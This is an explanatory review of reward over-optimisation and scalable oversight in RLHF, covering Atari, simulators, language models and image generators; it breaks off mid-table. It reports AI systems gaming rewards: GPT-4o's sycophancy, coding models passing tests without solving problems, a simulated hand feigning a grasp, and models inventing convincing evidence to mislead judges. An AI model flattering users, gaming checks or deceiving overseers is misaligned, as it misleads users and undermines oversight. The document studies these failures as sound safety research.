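With equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above the mean has an expected quality only 2 points above it. The policy improves less than its score indicates, but a higher score still means better quality, so more optimisation never does harm.

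Quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the responses people compared. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and the policy will eventually write answers that are too long. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments and expect errors of this kind to cause most of the decline.

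### Frozen reward models in Atari

The Pong agent that kept the ball in play without trying to score had learned from a reward model whose labels all came from the start of training. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent gets into different situations as it improves, so early labels capture only part of the true reward. A random agent loses nearly every point, so its clips probably included very few examples of winning one. The labels came from an artificial judge that followed the game's score, so the failure can't be due to human error.

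Ibarz and colleagues tested frozen reward models more systematically. For each of nine games, they took the reward model from their best run with the full 6,800 labels, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had learned alongside their reward model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the actual score collapsed.

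Each of these reward models had already guided one agent to a good score, so it must have worked reasonably well in the situations that agent met. The new agent presumably took a different route and reached situations where the reward model worked poorly. When the team kept collecting labels, agents sometimes exploited the reward model for a while, especially if the labels were noisy. But the bad behaviour then showed up in the clips, and the annotator could rate it lower.

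### Larger networks and sudden failures

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more. They built nine flawed rewards in four simulators and varied the policy network's size by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The rewards were written by hand, so the experiments provide evidence about how policies exploit errors in a reward, not about how reward models acquire them. The table shows one reward from each simulator.

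| Simulator | True goal | Reward used in training | What larger networks did | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merging onto a highway | Short commutes | Average speed | Stopped the merging cars | Fell suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | Health, economy and low political cost | Health and economy only | Imposed restrictions before there were visible signs of infection | Fell suddenly |
| Blood glucose control | Low cost to the patient | Low health risk | Gave more insulin | Fell without a sudden change |
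| Atari's Riverraid | Game score | Staying alive with little shooting | Flew better and survived longer | Did not fall |

In the traffic simulator, small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks learned to park the car they controlled on the ramp, so the cars waiting behind it never reached the highway. Average speed still went up because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp.

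The true reward fell with five of the nine training rewards, and in four of those cases it dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to catch such failures. Checking whether the training reward correlates with the true reward doesn't help much either, because in most cases the two were still positively correlated after training.

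Whether some of these results count as failures depends on the researchers' choice of true goal. The larger glucose controllers kept patients safer, and failed only in that a patient short of money might have preferred a cheaper treatment. The traffic example is more convincing, because nobody who wanted faster roads would have wanted that result.

### The curve for language models

Stiennon and colleagues measured over-optimisation with real people. They trained summarisers against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Length may have been part of the problem. When labelers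 had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time.

When the team used best-of-n sampling to maximise ROUGE, the hand-written score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the learned reward. The learned reward was therefore safer to optimise, though still not safe to optimise without limit.

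Mapping the whole curve takes far more human judgments than most teams can buy, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to measure true quality.

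Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in the gold score was close to

R = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the reward model. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b how quickly the errors catch up. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the slope of the curve is 1 − 0.4d, which reaches zero at d = 2.5. The best KL divergence is therefore 2.5², or 6.25, and the gain there is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25.

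For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This shows what the curve means in practice, with the same invented values of a and b.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Sixteen samples give about four fifths of the best possible gain. Going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 takes over forty times as much computing and makes the result slightly worse. The team chose the real formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results at 60,000.

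Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, with its own values of a and b:

R = d(a − b log d)

The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak. At twice the distance of the peak, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while reinforcement learning still has about 61% of it, whatever the values of a and b. But reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy, because each update builds on the one before, whereas best-of-n only selects among responses the starting policy has generated. A KL of 10 therefore means different things for the two methods, and the team warns against using KL to compare them. The methods looked more alike when the team plotted true quality against the learned reward, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak in true quality.

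Larger reward models had smaller values of b, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

The artificial judge is the main weakness of this evidence. It is a larger network of the same kind as the reward models it trained, so it and they may share errors that a person would notice. It also can't reveal cases where people's choices fail to reflect what they want. The rise and fall are well established, because Stiennon's labelers saw them too, but the exact curve might differ with human judges.

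### More data, or no reward model at all

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that direct preference training over-optimises even though it has no separate reward network. They used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. However, a quadratic curve in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so these data don't show which of the two is right.

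Correcting for length in the training objective didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and those held closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. So the policy learns these errors from a limited set of comparisons, with or without a separate reward model.

That raises the question of how much more data would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat choosing a response as picking the largest of many random draws from a bell curve when noisy comparisons are the only guide. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, their theory makes the achievable gain roughly proportional to

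√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the reference model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Because this limit grows only logarithmically, extra data helps little. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6. That is 500 times as much labelling, but it only roughly doubles the sensible KL budget and raises the gain by about 40%.

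Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of this formula with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, a negligible difference. The square root had a statistically clear advantage for the two larger reward models when the labels were free of noise. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool, without human labels or actual policy training, so the formula can so far guide how a KL budget should grow but can't be used to calculate one.

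### Fresh feedback and the KL penalty

In their Atari work, Christiano and colleagues addressed this by continuing to ask for labels while the agent learned. They lowered the rate over time, asking about half as often once the agent had trained for twice as long. Collecting labels during training is easy in a simulator, where the agent plays all day and a person can judge a clip in seconds.

Language-model teams relied more on the KL penalty, since they had a competent reference model to stay near. But in experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did no more than stopping training early would. True quality depended on how far the policy had moved from the reference model, and a policy that moved as far without a penalty was just as good. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, the penalty can limit how far the policy moves,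 but teams still have to measure true quality to know where to set that limit.

A KL limit also does not distinguish changes that matter to people from those that don't. Suppose the reference model opens 10% of its answers with a compliment, and training makes the policy open every answer with one but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, so a limit of 6.25, the best value in the earlier example, would allow this constant flattery.

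Fresh labels can correct a specific bad habit like this one, provided that people dislike it. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a team splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain should rise by

b · d · log k

With a = 1, b = 0.2, d = 10 and four rounds, that adds about 2.8 to a gain of 5.4. The estimate assumes that a and b stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. The team didn't test either assumption, and says the formula must break down if the rounds become too short.

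The direct evidence on language models is mixed but mostly favours fresh data. Fresh data helped with GPT-2's Reddit summaries and in Asghari's simulations, but not with GPT-2's style tasks. In 2024, Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that online preference training gave clearly better results than offline training for the same KL divergence. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data fully explained the gap.

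In many language-model papers, "online" means that the policy writes new responses during training, even if a frozen reward model scores them. The Atari agents that exploited frozen reward models were online in this sense, since they generated new play throughout training. The Atari remedy was online in a different sense, because it added new judgments of that play. Tang's result therefore supports training on the policy's own responses, but it doesn't show that a frozen reward model is safe.

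Accurate new judgments are also hard to collect, as the GPT-2 team found when careless answers got into its reward model's training data. In Atari, a program supplied judgments without careless errors, so researchers had little reason to worry about this trade-off.

### Flattery and rigged tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. Telling people what they want to hear in this way is called sycophancy. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Results from automatic tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off.

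The ratings came from real people using a recent model, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of human feedback. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that pleases them, whether or not it serves them well, so collecting more of the same ratings would not have fixed the problem. The failure showed up on a measure that the training didn't optimise. OpenAI published no curve of quality against training, so outsiders can't tell whether quality rose before it fell or fell from the start.

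Other recent reports describe failures of automatic rewards. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described coding models that passed tests without solving the problem, for instance by writing code that works only for the test cases, and such reports continued into 2026. These failures are more like the CoastRunners boat's than the flattering chatbot's, because the flaw is in a check that somebody wrote. Learned rewards are still not safe either, as DeepSeek found with R1.

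### What simulators predicted and what they missed

The Atari experiments correctly predicted that a policy would exploit a reward model that nobody was updating, but there were other grounds for expecting this. By 2017, researchers who trained summarisers to maximise ROUGE had reported a similar failure, and Goodhart's law already held that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The Atari experiments added a demonstration with rewards learned from comparisons and evidence that fresh labels could help.

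Nobody could have used those experiments to work out how far to optimise a summariser. Three of the nine frozen reward models failed badly after 50 million steps, but a number of game steps doesn't correspond to any point on a language model's curve. The useful unit turned out to be distance from the starting policy, which matters little when that policy is random. The true reward did show the same general rise and fall in simulators, for example when Pan and colleagues trained Riverraid agents for longer on a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. However, the formulas came from experiments on language models.

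Results from simulators also poorly predicted the effect of a larger policy. Pan's results suggest that a larger network will exploit a flawed reward more, and that the increase may be sudden. Gao and colleagues expected something similar, but they found that true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gap between learned and true reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy had less to gain from optimisation because it started out better.

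The policies' starting points may explain the difference. Pan's networks began with random weights, so their size helped determine which strategies they could learn. Both of Gao's policies could already write almost any kind of answer. The flaws in the rewards also differed, because parking a car on a ramp exploits a single large loophole, while a learned reward for text probably has many small errors that a policy gradually learns to exploit.

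However, Gao's team tested only two policy sizes, which is not much evidence, and studied single written answers. They warn that their formulas may fail once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately. A coding model that either finds a way around its tests or doesn't is much like the car on the ramp, so the sudden failures in Pan's simulators may be a better warning for such models than the smooth curves.

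## When the overseer knows less than the model

Fresh labels can correct a policy's bad habits only if people recognise those habits as bad. In Atari a person can usually see who is winning, but someone who asks a model about an illness may be unable to tell good advice from bad. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based her argument for moving from games to large models on this difference.

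### Cotra's argument

Cotra expects that people will eventually have to supervise models that are more capable than almost everyone at almost everything, and she judges today's research by how well it prepares for that task. The rest of her argument has much less force for someone who rejects this premise, for example because they only want a better chatbot next year.

Cotra next claims that the problem rarely arises in small artificial settings. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that top players can't recognise as good, but nobody needs to, because the rules of Go determine who won. The problem arises only when the goal is fuzzy and the model knows more than its judges. Cotra thought GPT-3 might be an early example. Its training data included so much about symptoms and remedies that it could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it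 had learned to continue text the way a random internet user might.

The remaining premise is that people learn most from practising on whatever is closest to the real task. Engineers make progress by building prototypes, and working at full scale forces them to deal with details they would not have predicted. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* concludes that work on large models "stands a greater chance of scaling up to more capable systems" than work on "gridworlds and games" (a gridworld is a simple game played on a board of squares). Cotra expected researchers to gradually move away from games as large models became easier to use.

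One project she suggested to readers was the Minecraft benchmark that became BASALT, so she was not against using games. Her second premise is only that small settings *rarely* contain the problem. It describes the experiments people had run by 2021 and does not rule out building a simulator that does contain the problem. The third premise depends on what "closest" means. GPT-3's design is much closer to that of future models than an Atari agent's is, but a game in which the agent can see more than the judge may be closer in the respect that matters here.

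### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed a way to study the problem before models surpass everyone. She called it sandwiching because the model sits between people who are worse at the task and people who are better.

1. Experts train the model with demonstrations and feedback, which sets a standard.
2. People who lack the expertise try to train it to the same standard, using any help that doesn't come from the experts.
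3. The researchers compare the two results.

In English-French translation, the experts would speak both languages, while the non-experts might speak only one and have a dictionary. Help could come from a model that explains technical terms, a procedure that splits a hard judgment into easier ones, or better training for the judges. Cotra agreed with a commenter that none of the experts' data must be used in the second step, because the non-experts would then be relying on knowledge they are supposed to do without.

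The design is meant to let experts check the answer. If a method works across several tasks and skill levels, Cotra sees no particular reason why it should stop working once the model is slightly better than the best experts. This is an extrapolation, but researchers can test it up to the limit of expert knowledge.

A reader who reviewed Cotra's post 20 months later found little sandwiching work, although many people were by then using RLHF to make language models do particular things. Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version of sandwiching in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered exam questions and timed questions about long passages while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than either the model or people working alone. However, nobody trained a model on the improved answers, so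 the experiment covered only the first half of what Cotra wanted.

### Toy models and other doubts

One commenter thought Cotra had understated the value of small experiments. He recommended toy models, which are small artificial systems that contain the phenomenon being studied and little else. For example, a researcher could build a system that holds information its overseer can't reach, then test ways of extracting it. This would be much cheaper than fine-tuning a large model and, he thought, about as valuable.

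His main argument was that when a method works on a large model, many things could be responsible, so the result does little to confirm the idea behind the method. He wanted researchers to show an effect in a toy model first and then check it on real data.

Cotra replied that she would still bet on working at scale where possible, because people don't learn to manage contractors by working with toy models, and some solutions may depend on details of how large models behave. Both points fit the history of RLHF. Experiments in a simulator could have raised doubts about PPO's clipping, but they probably wouldn't have revealed that hurried labelers reward copying.

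Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft of the proposal. Yudkowsky was cautiously positive about it compared with most other work, but he doubted that success would extend to much more capable systems, because a method might help non-experts only while the model is too weak to model human psychology in detail, or only while training applies little pressure. He wanted researchers to list the conditions in their experiment that might be necessary for its success. He was more hopeful about finding and using the medical knowledge inside GPT-3 than about training the model from outside as a black box.

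Hubinger worried that people trying to make a model useful for a task such as medical advice would spend most of their time on task-specific engineering. He would have preferred to ask them to make GPT-3 answer questions honestly. Cotra replied that his proposal would encourage work on errors that people can already spot, and Hubinger found her reply partly convincing.

Yudkowsky's doubt weakens the third premise, though it applies at least as much to games and so gives no reason to prefer them. If models change in kind when they learn to manipulate their judges, practice on GPT-3 may also be practice on the wrong problem, and researchers could learn more from a small experiment that deliberately includes manipulation.

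### The hand that only seemed to grasp

A simulated robot had fooled its human overseers four years before Cotra's post. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the company's work with Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it from video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

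The policy could do this without understanding cameras or people. Its judges saw a flat image, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. They presumably preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and the policy learned the easier way to produce them. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

Because the simulator had the exact position of the hand and the object, a researcher could count, without experts, how often people approve of a failed grasp, and could repeat the count with different cameras or aids. In *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, written for Open Philanthropy's call for research proposals, Cotra asks how people could train an agent in a virtual environment that is partly hidden from them or works in ways they don't understand. She said, though, that she was especially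 interested in proposals that used GPT-3 or a similar model.

Being unable to see an object differs somewhat from lacking expertise, though. Anyone can judge a grasp once the depth is visible, but a person who doesn't know tax law can't judge tax advice well just by seeing the whole answer. Cotra's other example, an environment whose dynamics the judges don't understand, is closer to missing expertise, because judges could watch every move in a game without knowing its rules and still have no idea which moves are good.

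### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same failure in language models, using two tasks with checkable answers so that it could compare what people approved of with what was right.

In the first task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice between two options. Judges had three minutes, and reading the whole passage at an ordinary speed would take around 15, so they had to rely on the argument and a quick search of the text. The correct answers came from several people working without a time limit and were used much as experts' judgments are in sandwiching. In the second task, a model wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct. They could run the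 program and write their own tests.

The team trained the models with PPO. For questions, it used either a reward model trained on general preferences from the website ChatbotArena or one trained on people's judgments of this task. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Using two simple tests imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 per program. The table compares people's judgments before and after training.

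| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the higher figures can't come from a change in which problems it failed. The judges also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

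Before training, the model often began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students judging them relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the judge wrongly accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The program from the model before training passed 58.3% but failed the judge's first test.

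When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, correctness improved and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs, so reinforcement learning itself was not the problem. They conclude that the policy exploited weaknesses that the training reward shared with human judges.

This conclusion is now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They admit that their evidence is partial, but argue that the bugs alone cast doubt on the conclusions. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

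The human judgments still show that people can approve of a model more even when it hasn't improved, but it is unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. The commenter's warning about causes applies here, since many parts of a large training pipeline could be responsible for a result. Simulators can have bugs too, but rerunning an experiment in one usually takes far fewer resources.

The failure seen with the simulated hand seems to have carried over, since both policies made their work look better to someone with limited information. The remedy did not carry over, because no equivalent of the white lines would let a person check a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. A tool that finds the relevant paragraph might help, though.

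### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Wen's experiment took 150 hours of human work to study a few models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) needed less human work because they replaced the less knowledgeable person with a smaller model. They tested the same approach on language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling, so theirs is one of the few studies that can show whether a remedy found in one setting works in another.

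Each experiment had three stages:

1. The team trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with mistakes.
2. It trained a much larger pretrained model on those labels.
3. It trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

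Suppose the small supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student (the large model trained on the supervisor's labels) gets 72%, and the same large model trained on correct answers gets 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, so the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as the model trained on correct answers. The measure becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the model trained on correct answers is small. If that model scored 62%, one point of noise in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5.

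A student model can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires. The labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. For example, a model that knows what a positive review looks like may learn to identify positive reviews even if some labels are wrong. But the student can also learn to copy the mistakes in the labels.

The team tried different remedies for this, and they helped in different places.

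| Setting | PGR with ordinary training | What helped | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding confidence | From about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 0.4 for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size | Better results across wide gaps |
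| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | About 0.1, rarely over 0.2 | Extra training on the responses without labels | About 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

The confidence method lets the student overrule its supervisor by training it on a mix of the supervisor's label and the student's own answer, with the student's answer first rounded to yes or no. Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% chance that the answer is yes, the student gives 90%, and the two count equally. The student's 90% rounds to 1, so the training target is (0.3 + 1)/2 = 0.65 instead of 0.3. This helps when the student is confident and right, but it also reinforces the student's confident mistakes.

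For chess, the team used bootstrapping, where the small model trains a slightly larger one, which then trains a still larger one. This makes sense when each small step loses little, and in chess the PGR fell as the gap between supervisor and student grew. The PGR didn't fall this way on the other tasks, and bootstrapping brought only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling. The confidence method did not work on the ChatGPT preferences.

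Someone who had tested these remedies only on chess would therefore have chosen bootstrapping and seen no benefit in reward modelling, the setting closest to RLHF. All three settings used pretrained language models from the same family, and the chess puzzles were text, so a different starting policy can't explain the result. This is evidence that the task alone can change which method works, which is a reason not to rely on any one convenient test, whether a game or a language benchmark.

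The study also leaves out some of what makes human supervision difficult. The small models' errors may be easier to recognise than people's errors. A future model will have been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may predict people's mistakes better than the large models here predicted the small models' mistakes. The experiments also used fixed labels, without reinforcement learning, so the large models had no opportunity to search for answers that fool their supervisors.

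### Follow-ups in 2025 and 2026

Joshua Engels and colleagues added that missing opponent in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). They had language models play four games in which a weaker overseer faced a stronger model. The team estimated how often a well-planned chain of overseers, each checking one somewhat stronger than itself, would succeed against a model 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a gap that size would give the stronger player about 91% of the points.

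The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding a backdoor hidden in code and 9.4% for a war game. A team that had studied only debate would have been much more hopeful about oversight. Cotra thought small settings rarely contained a gap between overseer and model. These games do contain one, but its estimated effect still differs from game to game.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing without the weak supervisor and having a pretrained model label examples itself. The method searches for a set of labels that are consistent and that the model can predict from one another. In tests on checking mathematics answers, judging truthfulness and reward modelling, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones, and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. However, the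 method can't find any part of a fuzzy goal that the model has no prior notion of, such as somebody's private taste for poems that mention the sun, so people still have to supply that part.

In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to a group of Claude agents, which proposed methods and tested them on small open models. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with the 0.23 that two human researchers had reached in a week using methods from earlier work. On data new to the agents, their best method scored 0.94 for mathematics but 0.47 for coding. Most of the gain disappeared in the move to a large model, where the method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it in training Claude Sonnet 4, a production-scale model. A search that keeps whatever scores highest in one small-scale setting will tend to find methods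 that exploit that setting's peculiarities.

### Simulated judges

Most of these experiments used cheaper substitutes for people, as does much of the work comparing feedback methods. The resulting rankings of methods are useful only if feedback from real people would have produced similar ones.

B-Pref, a benchmark that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2021, is a common choice for robots. It covers simulated walking and object handling, and its artificial teachers have access to the hidden reward but make human-like errors. A teacher chooses between two clips by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in total reward multiplied by a constant β. A lower β makes the choice more random. A short-sighted teacher gives less weight to the start of each clip. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next, the first step of a 25-step clip has only 8% of the weight of the last. Other teachers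 give the wrong answer one time in ten, skip pairs in which both clips are poor, or call close pairs equal.

This lets researchers test which kinds of error a method can tolerate. Both of the algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested performed worse when a tenth of the answers were wrong. But the simulated teachers' errors are based on the researchers' guesses about how people err, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the methods would rank the same way with feedback from real people. The Atari experiments give some reason to doubt that they would, because the contractors who rewarded Ibarz's agents for promising exploration departed from the task's goal systematically, not at random.

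The evidence is better for language, since AlpacaFarm's simulated judges ranked methods almost exactly as people did, at about a fiftieth of the cost of crowdworkers. Because these judges evaluate the text of the responses, they can reproduce some human preferences, such as one for longer answers, whereas B-Pref's simulated teachers can only add errors to a numerical reward.

Agreement with people is the wrong standard, however, when people can't judge the work. A perfect imitation of Wen's three-minute judges would have preferred the model after training, although it was hardly more often correct than before. AlpacaFarm has no hidden measure of quality that could reveal this kind of error, because most of its instructions have no single right answer. B-Pref has a hidden reward, and researchers could add a judge who sees only part of the scene. They could then see which methods rank higher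 by that judge's approval than by the hidden reward.

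## Multimodal models and agents that act

Some systems resemble both the Atari agent and the chatbot. A vision-language model answers questions about pictures, an image generator builds a picture over dozens of steps, and some robots turn a spoken or written request into movements. Researchers have trained all of these with human feedback, and in some cases have brought methods developed for chatbots back to games and robots.

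### Answers about pictures

A vision-language model is a language model joined to a network that processes images. It often hallucinates, here meaning that it describes things that aren't in the picture. Asked about a photo of a kitchen table, it may mention a fruit bowl because kitchen tables often have one. Someone comparing two long answers may choose the better-written one without noticing that it describes a bowl that isn't there.

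Two projects from 2023 tried to reduce hallucination in different ways. LLaVA-RLHF kept comparisons and PPO, but its team asked people to pick the response that hallucinated more. The team also gave the reward model extra facts, such as human-written captions, so that it didn't have to rely on the image alone. For RLHF-V, annotators instead corrected the wrong phrases in an answer, and the team trained the model with a version of DPO that gave the corrected words extra weight. Training on about 1,400 corrected answers cut hallucination by roughly a third, a better result than LLaVA-RLHF achieved with 10,000 comparisons.

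Corrections probably needed fewer labels because they show where the error is. If two words in a 60-word answer are wrong, a correction identifies them and supplies the right ones, whereas choosing a different answer doesn't show which words were wrong.

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) returned to comparisons but collected much more detail. More than 50 annotators spent two months on about 30,000 questions and produced over 120,000 comparisons. They scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the responses, and explained their choices. A question that needed a long answer about an image took over eight minutes on average. To get a useful pair from a tie, annotators wrote a correct response when all the responses were equally bad, and put deliberate errors into one when all were equally good.

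The reward model also changed, and now writes a critique of the response before giving a score based on that critique. The annotators' explanations were accurate but short, and training on them directly brought no significant improvement, so the team had GPT-4o expand them without adding new claims. The score still comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. One weakness is that the scoring part was trained on critiques based on human explanations, but in use it relies on critiques the model generates. If the critique leaves out the fruit bowl, the score probably won't account for it.

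Zhang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in reward. They report gains of 19.5% in conversation and 60% in safety.

They paid for human labels because GPT-4o was clearly worse than human experts at comparing answers about images. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges had been a good substitute for people, but only on text. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap may have closed. Many developers were already using AI help at the time, and *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) lists several large datasets for training critic models that researchers built this way. Its own test of reward models pairs wrong AI answers with versions that people corrected.

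### Each denoising step as an action

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) applies policy gradients to this process, using a method called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

A policy gradient needs the log probability of whatever the policy produced. For text, this is the sum of the log probabilities of the tokens. For a diffusion model, it would mean adding up the probabilities of every sequence of noisy images that could have led to the finished picture, which nobody can compute. DDPO uses only the sequence that actually occurred:

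- The state is the prompt, the number of the step and the current noisy image.
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image.
- The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished picture gets a score.

At each step the model draws the next image from a bell curve centred on its prediction, so the probability is easy to calculate. Suppose the model predicts a brightness of 0.50 for one pixel, the standard deviation is 0.10, and the random draw gives 0.60. The gradient of the log probability with respect to the prediction is

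(0.60 − 0.50) / 0.10² = 10

The update moves the prediction towards 0.60 if the finished picture scores above the baseline, and away from 0.60 if it scores below.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which treats the finished picture as a single action and trains more heavily on pictures with high scores. DDPO did much better, even when reward-weighted regression ran for several rounds. In Ahmadian's result for text, treating the whole response as one action did no harm, because a response has the same exact log probability whether it is treated as one action or many. Diffusion models lack this property, so reward-weighted regression has to use a rough approximation for images.

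DDPO returns to the many-step form of a game but has few of a game's difficulties, because nothing outside the model responds between steps and the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. The simplest version is REINFORCE with the final reward applied to every step. A second version makes several updates on each batch and uses PPO's clipping, which is useful for text in the same situation.

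The rewards ranged from file size, which a program can measure exactly, to beauty, which the team scored with a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. Another reward measured how well a picture matched its prompt. A vision-language model described the picture, and a program compared the description with the prompt, so nobody had to label anything.

### Flow-GRPO and later methods

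Most newer image generators use flow matching, in which the same starting noise always leads to the same picture, so a reinforcement learning policy can't try different actions along the way. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding random noise at each step and adjusting the model's movement to compensate, so that in theory the distribution of images at every stage stays the same. It then applies GRPO, which compares several pictures made from the same prompt.

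Exploration had seldom been a problem for chatbots, but here it had to be tuned, as it is in a simulator. The model learned slowly with too little noise, while too much degraded the images so badly that every reward was zero and training failed. The team also found that rough images were good enough for training. Generating them in 10 steps instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

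The table shows the results with three different rewards. An automatic model called DeQA measured image quality, which was 4.07 before training.

| Reward | Task score before training | Task score after, with KL penalty | Image quality with KL penalty | Image quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
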